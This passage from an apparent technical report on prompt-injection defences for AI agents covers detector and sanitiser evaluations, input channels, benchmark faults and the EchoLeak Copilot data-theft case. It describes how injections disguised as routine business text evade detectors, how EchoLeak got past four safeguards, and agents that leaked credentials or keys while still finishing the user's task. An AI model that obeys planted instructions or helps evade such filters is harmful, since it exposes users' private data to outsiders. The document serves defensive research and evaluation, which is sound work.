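People did better than the search attack on a selected subset of 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every combination, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the search attack beat the other two people who tried them all.

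Success rates for individual submissions are more mixed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the share of submissions that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions worked with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. The two groups of submissions may have differed in skill and effort, since the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

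### Attacks that look like ordinary business text

Many of the injections that got past the detectors resembled notes about company procedure. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step the assistant had to complete before finishing the user's task, and contained no obvious attempt to override the user.

Suppose the worker receives an email asking staff to copy a certain address on every change to a room booking. If the facilities team sent it, the assistant should probably comply. If a stranger sent it to collect the details of confidential meetings, complying would break the policy. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a detector that receives only the text cannot tell them apart, and flagging every message of this type would block a good part of the company's mail. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that detectors could not have flagged the successful injections in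 their tests out of context without many more false alarms.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that existing defences fail partly because they judge each piece of incoming text on its own, without checking whether the agent is still doing the user's task. Liu's results suggest that showing the detector the user's request isn't a simple fix. Sheltron, a small classifier that can accept the request alongside the tool result, caught 9.0% of AgentDojo injections with the request and 20.1% without it, at 1% false alarms. Its documentation doesn't describe this use, though, so its training may not have prepared it for the extra text.

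Liu's two judges always received the request but still missed many injections. One caught 69% of the BIPIA injections in one group of attacks on code, but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. The judges were told to look for unwanted actions. A broader instruction might have caught more of the injections that changed answers, but probably with more false alarms.

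### Was the test too hard?

A stranger who emails the office assistant would not normally see the detector's confidence score or get 800 attempts without anyone noticing. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous access and computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken. They didn't try to measure how much effort a real attacker would need, and someone running a detector could reasonably reply that this effort is what matters to them.

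A company that limits the number of attempts may get real protection from a defence that would eventually fail. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which tested models without separate detectors, found that the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. But PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector can all be downloaded, so attackers don't always need to practise on the company's system. The people in the competition also didn't know which defences they faced, if any, although they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

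The percentages are not a ranking of the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. On AgentDojo, they used 80 of the test cases. The rates also depend on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 49% of cases against PIGuard and 56% against Model Armor. They expect that a larger budget would raise these rates, but did not show this.

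They still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results are strongest as evidence against the claim that detectors can enforce a policy, because enforcement has to hold however much help the attacker had. The tests were not designed to measure how much a detector lowers the risk from attackers with less time and information.

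### Defences published since

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect injection earlier in 2025, with success rates above 50% against each. Developers of new defences therefore had ample warning. Some now test against adaptive attacks, but their tests are usually much narrower than those by Nasr and colleagues.

*MINE* (2026) removes suspicious passages, so it is closer to a sanitiser. It was tested against an attacker who knew its algorithm and settings. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on one set of documents and 23.20% on another with longer documents. That is a good result, but it covers only one attack, designed by the people who built the defence.

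In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen and colleagues propose AEGIS, a detector that checks the protected model's internal activations for signs of an instruction. It missed at most 0.2% of the injections from eight known attacks and raised false alarms on 2.9% of harmless inputs. Its training data contained examples of two of those attacks, and all eight ran with standard settings, so the result is little evidence of how well AEGIS would detect attacks designed to evade it.

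A failed attack can also give a misleading impression of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, describes an attempt to test the method with an attack that learns from its successes. In most configurations the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not treat this failure as evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues are equally cautious about failed attacks, as Anderson was about tiger teams.

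No detector seems to have survived a comparable attack by outsiders, leaving aside deployed products whose makers report their own tests, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. This is weak evidence that none could, because few detectors have faced such an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine configurations meant to protect secrets. One defence, which used ordinary application code to check the model's answers, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

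## Inputs that do not pass through the user's prompt

Detectors received the attacks in the tests, but a filter on the user's prompt may never receive them, because most of what an agent reads comes from sources other than that prompt.

### One request, nine points of entry

Suppose the worker types, "The supplier wants to move Thursday's delivery. Check whether our contract allows that and reply." The detector correctly finds nothing wrong with this.

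The context contained outside text before she typed anything. An outside firm wrote the description of the calendar tool (1), and the assistant's memory includes a summary it wrote of an earlier email from the supplier (2). The assistant now searches the mailbox and reads the supplier's latest email (3). It opens the attached schedule (4), which includes a photo of a notice (5), and follows a link to the supplier's delivery terms (6). A second link is broken, so the supplier's server returns an error message (7). A search of the company's files returns passages from the contract, which the supplier's lawyers helped write (8). The assistant then asks the supplier's booking system, itself an AI agent, which other days are free (9), and drafts the reply.

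Outside text has entered the context at nine points, and the prompt filter has checked none of it. If the worker then types, "Thanks, now tell the warehouse," the filter checks only that new message, even though the earlier text is normally still in the context.

The same holds for most channels an agent might use:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Does a filter on the user's prompt check it? |
|---|---|---|
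| Web pages | The site's owner, advertisers, anyone who can post a comment | No |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | No |
| Files | The author, and anyone with permission to edit | Only if the user uploads the file and the filter opens uploads |
| Retrieved passages | Anyone who can add to the collection being searched | No |
| Tool outputs and error messages | The service behind the tool, and people whose text it passes on | No |
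| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | No |
| Stored memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | No |
| Images | Whoever made or edited the image | Only if the user uploads the image and the filter can read images |
| Earlier turns | The user, the model, and every source it has already read | Only the user's own messages, at the time she sent them |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent's operator, and the sources that agent reads | No |
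| Group chats | Every member of the chat | Only if the software treats the messages as prompts |

Memory complicates filtering because it separates text from its source. If the assistant summarises a hostile email and saves the summary, the next session starts with a note that the assistant wrote. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) cites earlier research on OpenClaw, an agent that works with its owner's files, email and chat accounts, which found that the agent's background activity could silently pollute its memory.

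An attacker who can write to a channel still needs the agent to read the text. Chang and colleagues tested 11 standard search collections and found that ordinary queries never retrieved planted text unless the attacker had optimised it for retrieval. In one test with several cooperating agents, a single optimised email caused GPT-4o to leak secret login keys in more than 80% of trials, although the user had only asked for a summary of emails on a common topic.

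### The same model through different channels

The LivePI benchmark measures how much an attack's success depends on the channel it arrives through. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat and web access, using test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. Their 169 test cases covered five harmful goals, such as emailing out wallet files, switching off the firewall or transferring money. An attack counted as successful only if it influenced the agent and the agent reached the harmful goal. The table gives the share of test cases that succeeded.

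| Model | Group chats (15 cases) | Code repositories (4) | Local documents (50) | Email (50) | Online tutorial (50) | All cases (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 6% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% | 34% | 20% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12% | 20% | 29.6% |

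The totals don't show most of this variation. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest total, but 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against it came through group chats. Every model would have scored worse on a benchmark with more group-chat cases.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the channel, because the user's request and the form of the attack also differed. For instance, the attack on local documents was in a to-do list that the user had told the agent to complete. The samples are also small, so even 0 successes in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

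Group chats did so badly partly because of how OpenClaw labelled messages. It labelled tool results as such, but gave every group chat message the same label as a message from the agent's owner. By default, every member of the chat could also address the agent. A filter on prompts might well have checked these messages, since the software treated them as prompts. But a request to transfer money is legitimate if the owner sends it, and the wording doesn't show who sent it. Saltzer and Schroeder required a checking mechanism to identify the source of every request, and this deployment lost the source when it assembled the context.

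In the repository attacks, the harmful instructions were in program code that ran when the agent imported a package, so the model never had to read them. A filter on the model's context cannot catch such instructions, however many channels it covers. Zhao and colleagues treat the result as a warning about how severe such attacks can be, since four cases are too few to show how often they would work.

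### Twelve kinds of input to a coding agent

INFUSE, the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, covers command-shell agents in more detail. It sorts what these agents read into 12 types, including file contents, configuration files, repository metadata, logs, error messages, build output and files the agent produced earlier. Some of these inputs appear only as the agent works, so nobody could check them before the task starts.

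Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models on combinations of 40 tasks and 56 attacks, leaving out those where the task had no suitable place for the attack. Without a defence, a language-model judge found that the attack had influenced the agent in 19.6% of runs, averaged over the models. Automated checks found concrete evidence of influence, such as a changed file, in 15.4%. The judge's figures for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, though the lowest came from runs that a spending limit had cut short.

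INFUSE reports results by model, task and type of harm, but not by channel, so it doesn't establish which of the 12 channel types is most dangerous. Results differed widely between tasks. The attack influenced the agent in 51.6% of runs on a technical writing task and 4.6% on an image processing task. INFUSE examines five tasks with high rates, and in all five the agent had to explore its surroundings before acting. It doesn't compare them with tasks that had low rates, so the exploration may not be the cause.

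In one run, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini was removing insecure encryption from a Python project. The output of its first command contained a false notice that the agent had to review access to the project before continuing. The agent read a file of cloud credentials, copied them into a file in the project, and then resumed its original task. The user's request contained nothing that a filter on the prompt should have blocked.

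A user might not notice such an attack from the finished work. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, even though the attack influenced it in 26.3% of them. It often carried out the planted instructions as if they were a required step of the task.

These rates depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. A company therefore can't assume that the benchmark's rates apply to its own system, even if it uses one of the models tested.

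### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot closely resembles the office assistant. It answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

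*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot in which the attacker controlled the text of an email and a server to receive the stolen data. Only employees could use Copilot, but the attacker didn't need an account, and the employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything. She only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, which the researchers had written to match questions on many everyday topics.

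Four safeguards stood in the way:

- Microsoft's detectors for injected instructions should have kept the email out of the model's context. They missed it because its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee.
- Copilot removed external links from its answers, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them.
- The employee's browser would load images only from approved addresses. One approved Microsoft service, however, would fetch material from other addresses on request.
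- Copilot normally cites its sources, which could have alerted the employee to the email. The researchers got it to leave that citation out.

After Copilot read the email, it put sensitive data in the address of an image, which the browser tried to load automatically. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, explains that Microsoft's own service then passed the data to the attacker's server.

Anything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history, whatever it had retrieved from the employee's accounts, and details such as her name and organisation. This would include the documents she was asking about, but not everything she had permission to read.

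Microsoft classified the flaw as AI command injection that could disclose information to an unauthorised attacker. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack. Ravia doesn't say whether Microsoft improved its detectors, closed the routes by which data could leave, or did both.

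A filter on the employee's prompt would not have stopped the attack, because her question was innocent. Microsoft did filter incoming material, but its detector misjudged the email, which looked like ordinary business text. In the same way, many attacks got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence that filtering incoming material isn't enough than that Microsoft failed to filter it.

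Willison (2025) attributed the leak to a combination he had seen in a dozen other products: the system could access private data, read text from untrusted sources, and send data out. The office assistant needs all three abilities to do its job.

### Filtering every channel

Coverage is probably the easiest of the three conditions to meet, at least for text. All of the model's input passes through the software that assembles its context, so a developer can put one detector or sanitiser there instead of a separate one in each tool.

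Zhao and colleagues' defence for LivePI includes a filter of this kind, which checks the context for six families of suspicious patterns before the model reads it. A second layer checks each tool call before it runs. With both layers in place, none of the attacks reached its goal against GPT-5.3-Codex. In a separate test on ordinary tasks, the defence blocked one of 899 tool calls and sent eight to a person for approval.

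This result is weak evidence of how well the filter works on its own, because Zhao and colleagues never tested it without the second layer, which they describe as the main point of enforcement. They also wrote seven rules specifically for the wallets, firewall settings and other sensitive resources in the benchmark. The defence stopped some attacks by asking a person for approval, so a careless reviewer could still have let them through. It also inspected only samples from the beginning, middle and end of long tool outputs.

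Nguyen and colleagues tested filtering as the only defence. They had a guard model check untrusted material before the agent read it, and replaced anything the guard flagged with a placeholder. On the tasks where agents were most vulnerable, using either Llama Guard or Qwen Guard lowered the share of runs that the attack influenced from 58.2% to about 44%. The brackets and repeated reminders described earlier, which need no second model, were much more effective. The guards were developed to screen conversations for harmful content, so a detector trained on tool results would probably have caught more.

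INFUSE also includes defences that don't filter the input. MetaSecAlign, a training method, lowered the rate from 25.8% to 11.5% on one Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one. The attacks were static, however, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten this defence with adaptive ones. Two controls that checked the agent's commands against rules gave no measurable protection, but Nguyen and colleagues had adapted both from systems designed for other kinds of agent.

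For some inputs, a text filter is not enough, even at the right point. Images require a detector that can process images, and a filter may interpret hidden or encoded text differently from the model. A detector that checks each item separately can also miss an instruction split across several items. Checking the whole context at every step would help, but the filter would then have to process old material many times.

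Checks on tool results also slow the agent down, because it can't take its next step until they finish. INFUSE allowed agents a median of 30 steps per task. At that limit, a one-second check after each step would add as much as 30 seconds to a task. A small classifier would usually take less than a second, and a large language model could take longer. Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm.

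A source that a company trusts can contain text from strangers, so not filtering it to save time can let that text reach the model unchecked. For example, a company may have complete control of its customer database but let every customer type a name and a delivery note into it.

New integrations add input channels, because people connect an agent to another service so that it can read more. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes another flaw in Copilot, demonstrated by researchers in June 2026, that made a link's address an input channel. If an employee clicked a specially made link, Copilot could treat text in the address as an instruction, search for data she had access to, and send it out. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too, and there were no reports of real attacks.

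Channels can also change after a company has reviewed them. A supplier can rewrite a tool's description, or start including customer reviews in results that used to contain only prices. A filter at the point where the software assembles the context would still receive the new text, but a filter attached only to other tools, or set to skip this one because it returned only numbers, would miss it.

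## Sanitising tool outputs and retrieved documents

Even a filter that covers every channel needs a way to handle suspicious items. If the office assistant's detector drops the supplier's email because of one planted sentence, the worker also loses the delivery dates in it. A sanitiser between the tool and the agent tries to remove only the planted sentence and keep the dates.

Many sanitisers receive the user's request along with the tool's output, and can compare the output with the request, which they treat as trusted. If the worker has asked about a delivery, a line asking her to confirm the new date probably belongs in the email, while a line asking for her contact list probably doesn't.

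### Cleaning what comes back and trimming what goes out

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested about the simplest sanitiser possible, a general-purpose language model with a short prompt and no special training. They paired it with a second filter, the minimiser, which removes unnecessary information from whatever the agent sends to a tool. Each step of the agent's work then runs as follows:

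1. The agent proposes a tool call with its arguments, such as a recipient and a message.
2. The minimiser reads the user's request, the tool's description and the arguments, and keeps only what the tool needs.
3. The software runs the tool with the remaining arguments.
4. The sanitiser reads the user's request and the tool's output, and removes anything that would make the agent do something unrelated to the request.
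5. The agent reads the cleaned output, and either finishes or proposes another call.

The sanitiser rewrites the whole output in the same format instead of cutting passages out of the original, and adds a short explanation of what it removed. The minimiser checks what leaves the agent, so it isn't an input filter. When the office assistant asks the supplier's booking system which days are free, the minimiser might remove the contract price from the question.

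The table shows their main results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completed while injections were present, and attack success is the share of test cases in which the agent followed the injection.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
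| Protect AI's detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimiser | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Minimiser and sanitiser | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The sanitiser stopped every attack and left the agent far more useful than the detector did. Adding the minimiser therefore couldn't prevent any more attacks, and it lowered benign utility by another 16 percentage points because it often removed details that the tool needed. A company worried about leaks might still want the minimiser, since it stopped many attempts to steal data without looking for injections.

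It is less clear how much the sanitiser reduces benign utility. The detailed results in the same work give a benign utility of 67.7% with the sanitiser, which would make the loss 15 points instead of 9. Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at the nine tasks that failed repeatedly with the sanitiser in place and attributed seven of the failures to the agent's own mistakes. In the other two, the sanitiser had removed something the agent needed. The sanitiser's extra model calls also increased the time to run AgentDojo's tasks without attacks from 511 seconds to 1,697 seconds.

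### A stronger attack on two sanitisers

PromptArmor, another sanitiser from 2025, also uses a language model to find injected passages. Ordinary software then deletes them from the tool's output by approximate text matching. PromptArmor's published attack success rate on AgentDojo is 0.47%, so AgentDojo's standard attacks show little difference between it and the sanitiser that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested.

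They therefore built a harder, three-stage test and ran it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The first stage used one of the benchmark's own attacks. If that failed, the second stage tried seven templates that disguised the planted instruction as routine information. If those failed too, a language model rewrote the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

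The cascade succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor and 30% against the sanitiser. The fixed templates of the second stage accounted for 64 of the 75.5 percentage points against PromptArmor and 12.5 of the 30 against the sanitiser, so the sanitiser let through some attacks that nobody had tuned against it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think their sanitiser did better because it rewrites the output instead of finding and deleting passages. That is plausible, but the two defences also use different prompts, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

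In one successful attack, the sanitiser removed a conspicuous injection from a web page but left a second passage that was labelled as a verified request from the user. The sanitiser's explanation described the label as legitimate. However, the sanitiser had access only to the text, and a label inside untrusted text is not evidence of where the text came from.

The 30% probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve. The people who proposed the sanitiser ran the test themselves, on one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. They gave the attacker ten rounds of rewriting, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts when testing other defences.

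### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also checked whether the benchmarks themselves were sound, and found faults that distorted the results in both directions.

In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrote information that the user's task depended on. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection replaced the items and payment details in the file. No agent could have paid the bill, however well it resisted the injection. Another task required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent failed if it sent the right message and also a second one. After such faults were corrected, the undefended agent's utility under one of AgentDojo's attacks rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

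Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. Its agent plans its work and chooses tools for each step, and an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. But the benchmark added that tool to every step, whether or not the agent had chosen it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

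The correction made much less difference to Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate fell from 62.6% to 52.9%. This model tended to call every available tool at every step, which would include the attacker's. It also got a perfect score for usefulness this way, because the benchmark checked only whether the agent had called the expected tools.

A faulty baseline also exaggerates what a defence achieves. With GPT-4o, the sanitiser lowered attack success on the original Agent Security Bench by about 50 percentage points, to 16.3%. On the corrected version, the drop was less than 7 points, from 9.25% to 2.6%. The sanitiser stopped roughly three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks in both cases, but far fewer attacks succeeded without it on the corrected version.

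A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure usefulness, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. Its attacks are also weak by current standards. Without any defence, GPT-4o followed 8.3% of the basic injections and only 3.8% of the "enhanced" ones, perhaps because the added emphasis made them easier to recognise.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues nevertheless claim "perfect security" across four benchmarks. The attack success rates they report include the 16.3% on Agent Security Bench, which they attribute to attack tools that do harmless-looking things, and 0.3% on InjecAgent. The rate was zero on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, and on AgentDojo, but the AgentDojo test used only one familiar attack, inserted in many places. When the attack changed, the rate on the Slack tasks rose from zero to 30%. The zero on AgentDojo is therefore better evidence that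 the benchmark had become too easy than that the sanitiser could enforce a policy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also call for stronger, adaptive attacks in future benchmarks.

### Finding the text that takes control

A sanitiser that relies on a model to judge what looks suspicious can miss malicious text that looks innocent. Two other designs instead measure how the text affects a model.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, start from the observation that an injection has to make a model obey it. They give a small model the untrusted document and tell it to do whatever the document instructs. They then let it produce a single token and examine its attention weights, which are numbers for how much each token of the document contributed to that output. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that produce separate weights. The score of document token *k* is

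s(k) = max over layers *l* of (1/H) · Σ a(k, l, h), summed over the H heads *h* in the layer,

where a(k, l, h) is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to the token. Taking the highest layer average prevents uninformative layers from diluting a strong signal. The software smooths the scores along the document, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the group with the highest score if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to five times in case there are several injections.

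This is hard for an attacker to evade, because wording that makes a model more obedient should also raise the score. In tests on six collections of long documents, with Llama 3.1 8B answering the questions, the method cut the attack success rate from 27–100% to at most 4%. It had no measurable effect on answers about clean documents, and took about 1.8 seconds for a document of several thousand tokens. The attacks included strings optimised with GCG, and Geng and colleagues report that the method also withstood adaptive attacks. However, the main tests covered tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries, where an attack could cause a wrong answer but no agent could send or delete anything.

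*CausalArmor* waits until the agent proposes an action that could do damage, such as sending a message or writing a file. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, then measure how much the proposal depends on each part of the context. For a proposed action *Y* of |Y| tokens, a context *C*, and a part *X* of that context, the influence of *X* is

Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|.

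Suppose the assistant proposes to forward a contract to an outside address. A model gives this action a probability of 50% with the full context, 40% without the worker's request, and 0.01% without one particular email. Before dividing by length, the request has an influence of 0.2 and the email 8.5, so the email is almost certainly the reason for the action. The software flags any untrusted item whose influence exceeds that of the request minus a margin τ, so a higher τ makes the filter stricter. A smaller model calculates these probabilities because commercial services often don't reveal them.

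The sanitiser then cleans only the flagged items, and the agent chooses its action again. The software also hides any reasoning the agent produced after the injection entered, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's instruction. When this reasoning was left visible in the experiments, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

Because most tool results are harmless, cleaning them selectively avoids much of the overhead. Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor, which does this, on DoomArena, a benchmark of customer service conversations in which a language model reads the conversation and rewrites database entries to mislead the agent. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, while benign utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and tasks took 38% longer. An attacker that adapts to each conversation is a harder test than a fixed attack text, but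 adapting to the conversation is different from adapting to CausalArmor.

Kim and colleagues also derive a bound. If a task has *T* steps and *M* possible malicious actions,

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ)).

Here β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the untrusted text is removed, and γ measures the further advantage that the cleaned text gives the right action over a malicious one. With 20 steps and 5 malicious actions, β + γ = 10 limits the attacker's chance of success to 0.5%. If the sum is only 4, the bound is above 100% and so doesn't limit the attacker.

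The weak point is the assumption that γ is positive, which amounts to assuming that the sanitiser worked. An attacker will look for text on which it fails. Measurements on AgentDojo support the assumption for the attacks used there, but they don't give the value of γ for untested attacks. An attacker might also spread an instruction over several items so that none has much influence alone, although Kim and colleagues think this is hard to do in natural language. They advise against using CausalArmor as the only protection.

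### Keeping only the fields a task needs

A filter can also look for the data the agent needs instead of looking for injections. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) noticed in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools often return much more than the agent needs. An agent looking up an email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker can write anything.

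Before the agent calls a tool, the system prompts the model to specify the data it expects back, their format, and any limits on their values. For example, a date might have to follow a fixed pattern, and an age might have to lie between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, the model extracts only the data that fit this description, and the agent never reads the rest.

This doesn't help if the agent needs a long piece of free text, such as an email the user wants summarised. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a separate check, which shows the text to the model and tests whether it tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the agent receives the text unchanged. If it does, the model has to remove whatever prompted the call, or the software withholds the text.

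The next table gives their results on AgentDojo. The attack success rates are shares of test cases for the strongest of three static attacks.

| Model | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, extraction only | Benign utility, extraction and check | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, extraction and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
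| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

With both extraction and the check on free text in place, almost no attacks succeeded, but two of the three models lost over 40% of their usefulness. The check on free text caused much of the loss. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason at length were more likely to mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete it. Extraction alone reduced usefulness less, and Qwen3 32B kept a benign utility of 72.2% when it could see the whole conversation while extracting.

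### Instructions that belong in the data

In the corrected version of AgentDojo's bill task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to transfer the total to a given account. The agent has to follow this instruction to do what the user wants, even though it appears in untrusted data. Better detection can't solve this problem, because a sanitiser that removed every instruction would make the task impossible.

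Geng and colleagues assume that in practice the document the model works on "would not contain instructions". This is reasonable for answering a question about a research paper, but wrong for much of an office worker's mail, which asks the reader to do things. PISanitizer decides what to delete without using the user's request, so it has no basis for keeping a legitimate request for payment and removing an injected one.

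The sanitiser tested by Bhagwatkar and colleagues reads the user's request and removes only unrelated instructions. This works for a narrow request such as "pay the December bill", where an instruction to make one transfer is clearly relevant and one to send the account history elsewhere is not. But if the worker writes "Do what Maria's email asks" or "Deal with anything urgent in my inbox", every instruction in the mail is related to her request. A stranger's email asking for an urgent copy of the contract fits the second request as well as an email from her manager does.

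To handle this, the sanitiser would have to know who is entitled to ask for what. It can't learn that from the worker's request, and the text of the email can't be relied on because the attacker wrote it. Without that knowledge, the sanitiser can either keep the instructions and let some attacks through, or remove them and prevent the assistant from doing the job the worker gave it.

Measuring influence doesn't solve this problem. If the worker tells the assistant to do what an email asks, the exact action has to come from the email, so CausalArmor would probably measure more influence from the email than from her request. The selective sanitiser would then have to make the same judgement as one that cleans everything. The free-text check by Yu and colleagues has a similar problem, since a bill that the user wants paid should prompt a tool call.

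Some tool outputs are ambiguous even to people. In one InjecAgent test, the user asks for the latest email about a project, and the tool returns a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that, without more context, this could be a legitimate message. They attribute the sanitiser's few failures on InjecAgent to such cases.

### False facts contain no instruction to remove

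An attacker may not need to inject an instruction. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and someone has changed the account number on the invoice. The invoice still contains one request for payment, in the usual words and place, so a sanitiser that removes every injected instruction will still pass on the wrong number.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the lookup returns the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format, and the agent makes the kind of call the user wanted, so neither extraction nor the free-text check would detect the attack. They excluded such attacks from their evaluation because AgentDojo concentrates on unauthorised tool calls, and they knew of no comprehensive benchmark for attacks that use false data. A company can therefore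 learn very little about its exposure to false data from the near-zero rates on AgentDojo.

The persuasive document in the biomedical experiment by Chen, He and colleagues also worked by stating something untrue. To catch it, a filter would need accurate information from another source. This is sometimes possible for account numbers. The company can compare the number on the invoice with a register of suppliers that outsiders can't edit, and stop the payment if the two differ. That check would work without analysing the invoice's wording.

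### Why strict formats give stronger assurance, and where they fail

Suppose the assistant needs only a new delivery date from the supplier's booking system, and ordinary code rejects any answer that isn't one of the next 30 working days. An attacker who fully controls the booking system can then only choose among 30 values, and the company can check that none of them contains an instruction to send a file. The assistant might still choose an inconvenient date or make a mistake of its own, but the attacker can no longer use this channel to give it instructions.

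A company can't test a sanitiser on every possible piece of free text. There are far too many possible 200-word emails alone, so it can only test a sample and hope that the sanitiser treats the rest similarly. A strict format also lists what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, which is the approach Saltzer and Schroeder preferred.

This assurance depends on code doing the final check. In the system by Yu and colleagues, a language model applies the format while reading the attacker's text, so the text might influence the result. With extraction alone, the average success rate across the three attacks was still between 1% and 2.3%, depending on the model. If code checked the extracted value against a fixed list, an attacker who fully misled the model could still obtain only a value on the list. The developer should also set the format in advance, because a model that has read hostile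 text in an earlier result might ask for the wrong fields.

Restricting a field to permitted values gives less assurance as those values become more varied. An attacker can choose between two values for a yes-or-no answer and among a few dozen for a date. An email address can take an enormous number of values, most of which belong to strangers. A product name or subject line can hold a short instruction, so checking its length and characters gives little protection.

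Many tasks also have no suitable format. The agent may not know what it needs until it has read an error message or looked around a code repository. When the worker asks whether the contract allows a later delivery, the answer depends on the wording of a clause. A company could give the contract to a separate model that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. The supplier's lawyers might then write something in the contract that causes a wrong answer, but they couldn't make the assistant send a file. CaMeL, which controls an agent's actions, belongs to a family of designs that often keep untrusted text away from the main model in a similar way. A yes or no doesn't help if the worker wants the assistant to summarise the clause and draft a reply from the summary, and any useful summary would be long enough to contain an instruction.

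## Encoded input that the model can read and the filter cannot

An encoded paragraph in one of the office assistant's emails is harmless if neither the detector nor the model can decode it. If both can, the detector can judge it like any other paragraph. The danger comes from text that only the model can decode, because it breaks the second condition for enforcement, that the filter must read each input as the model reads it.

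### How the two readings come apart

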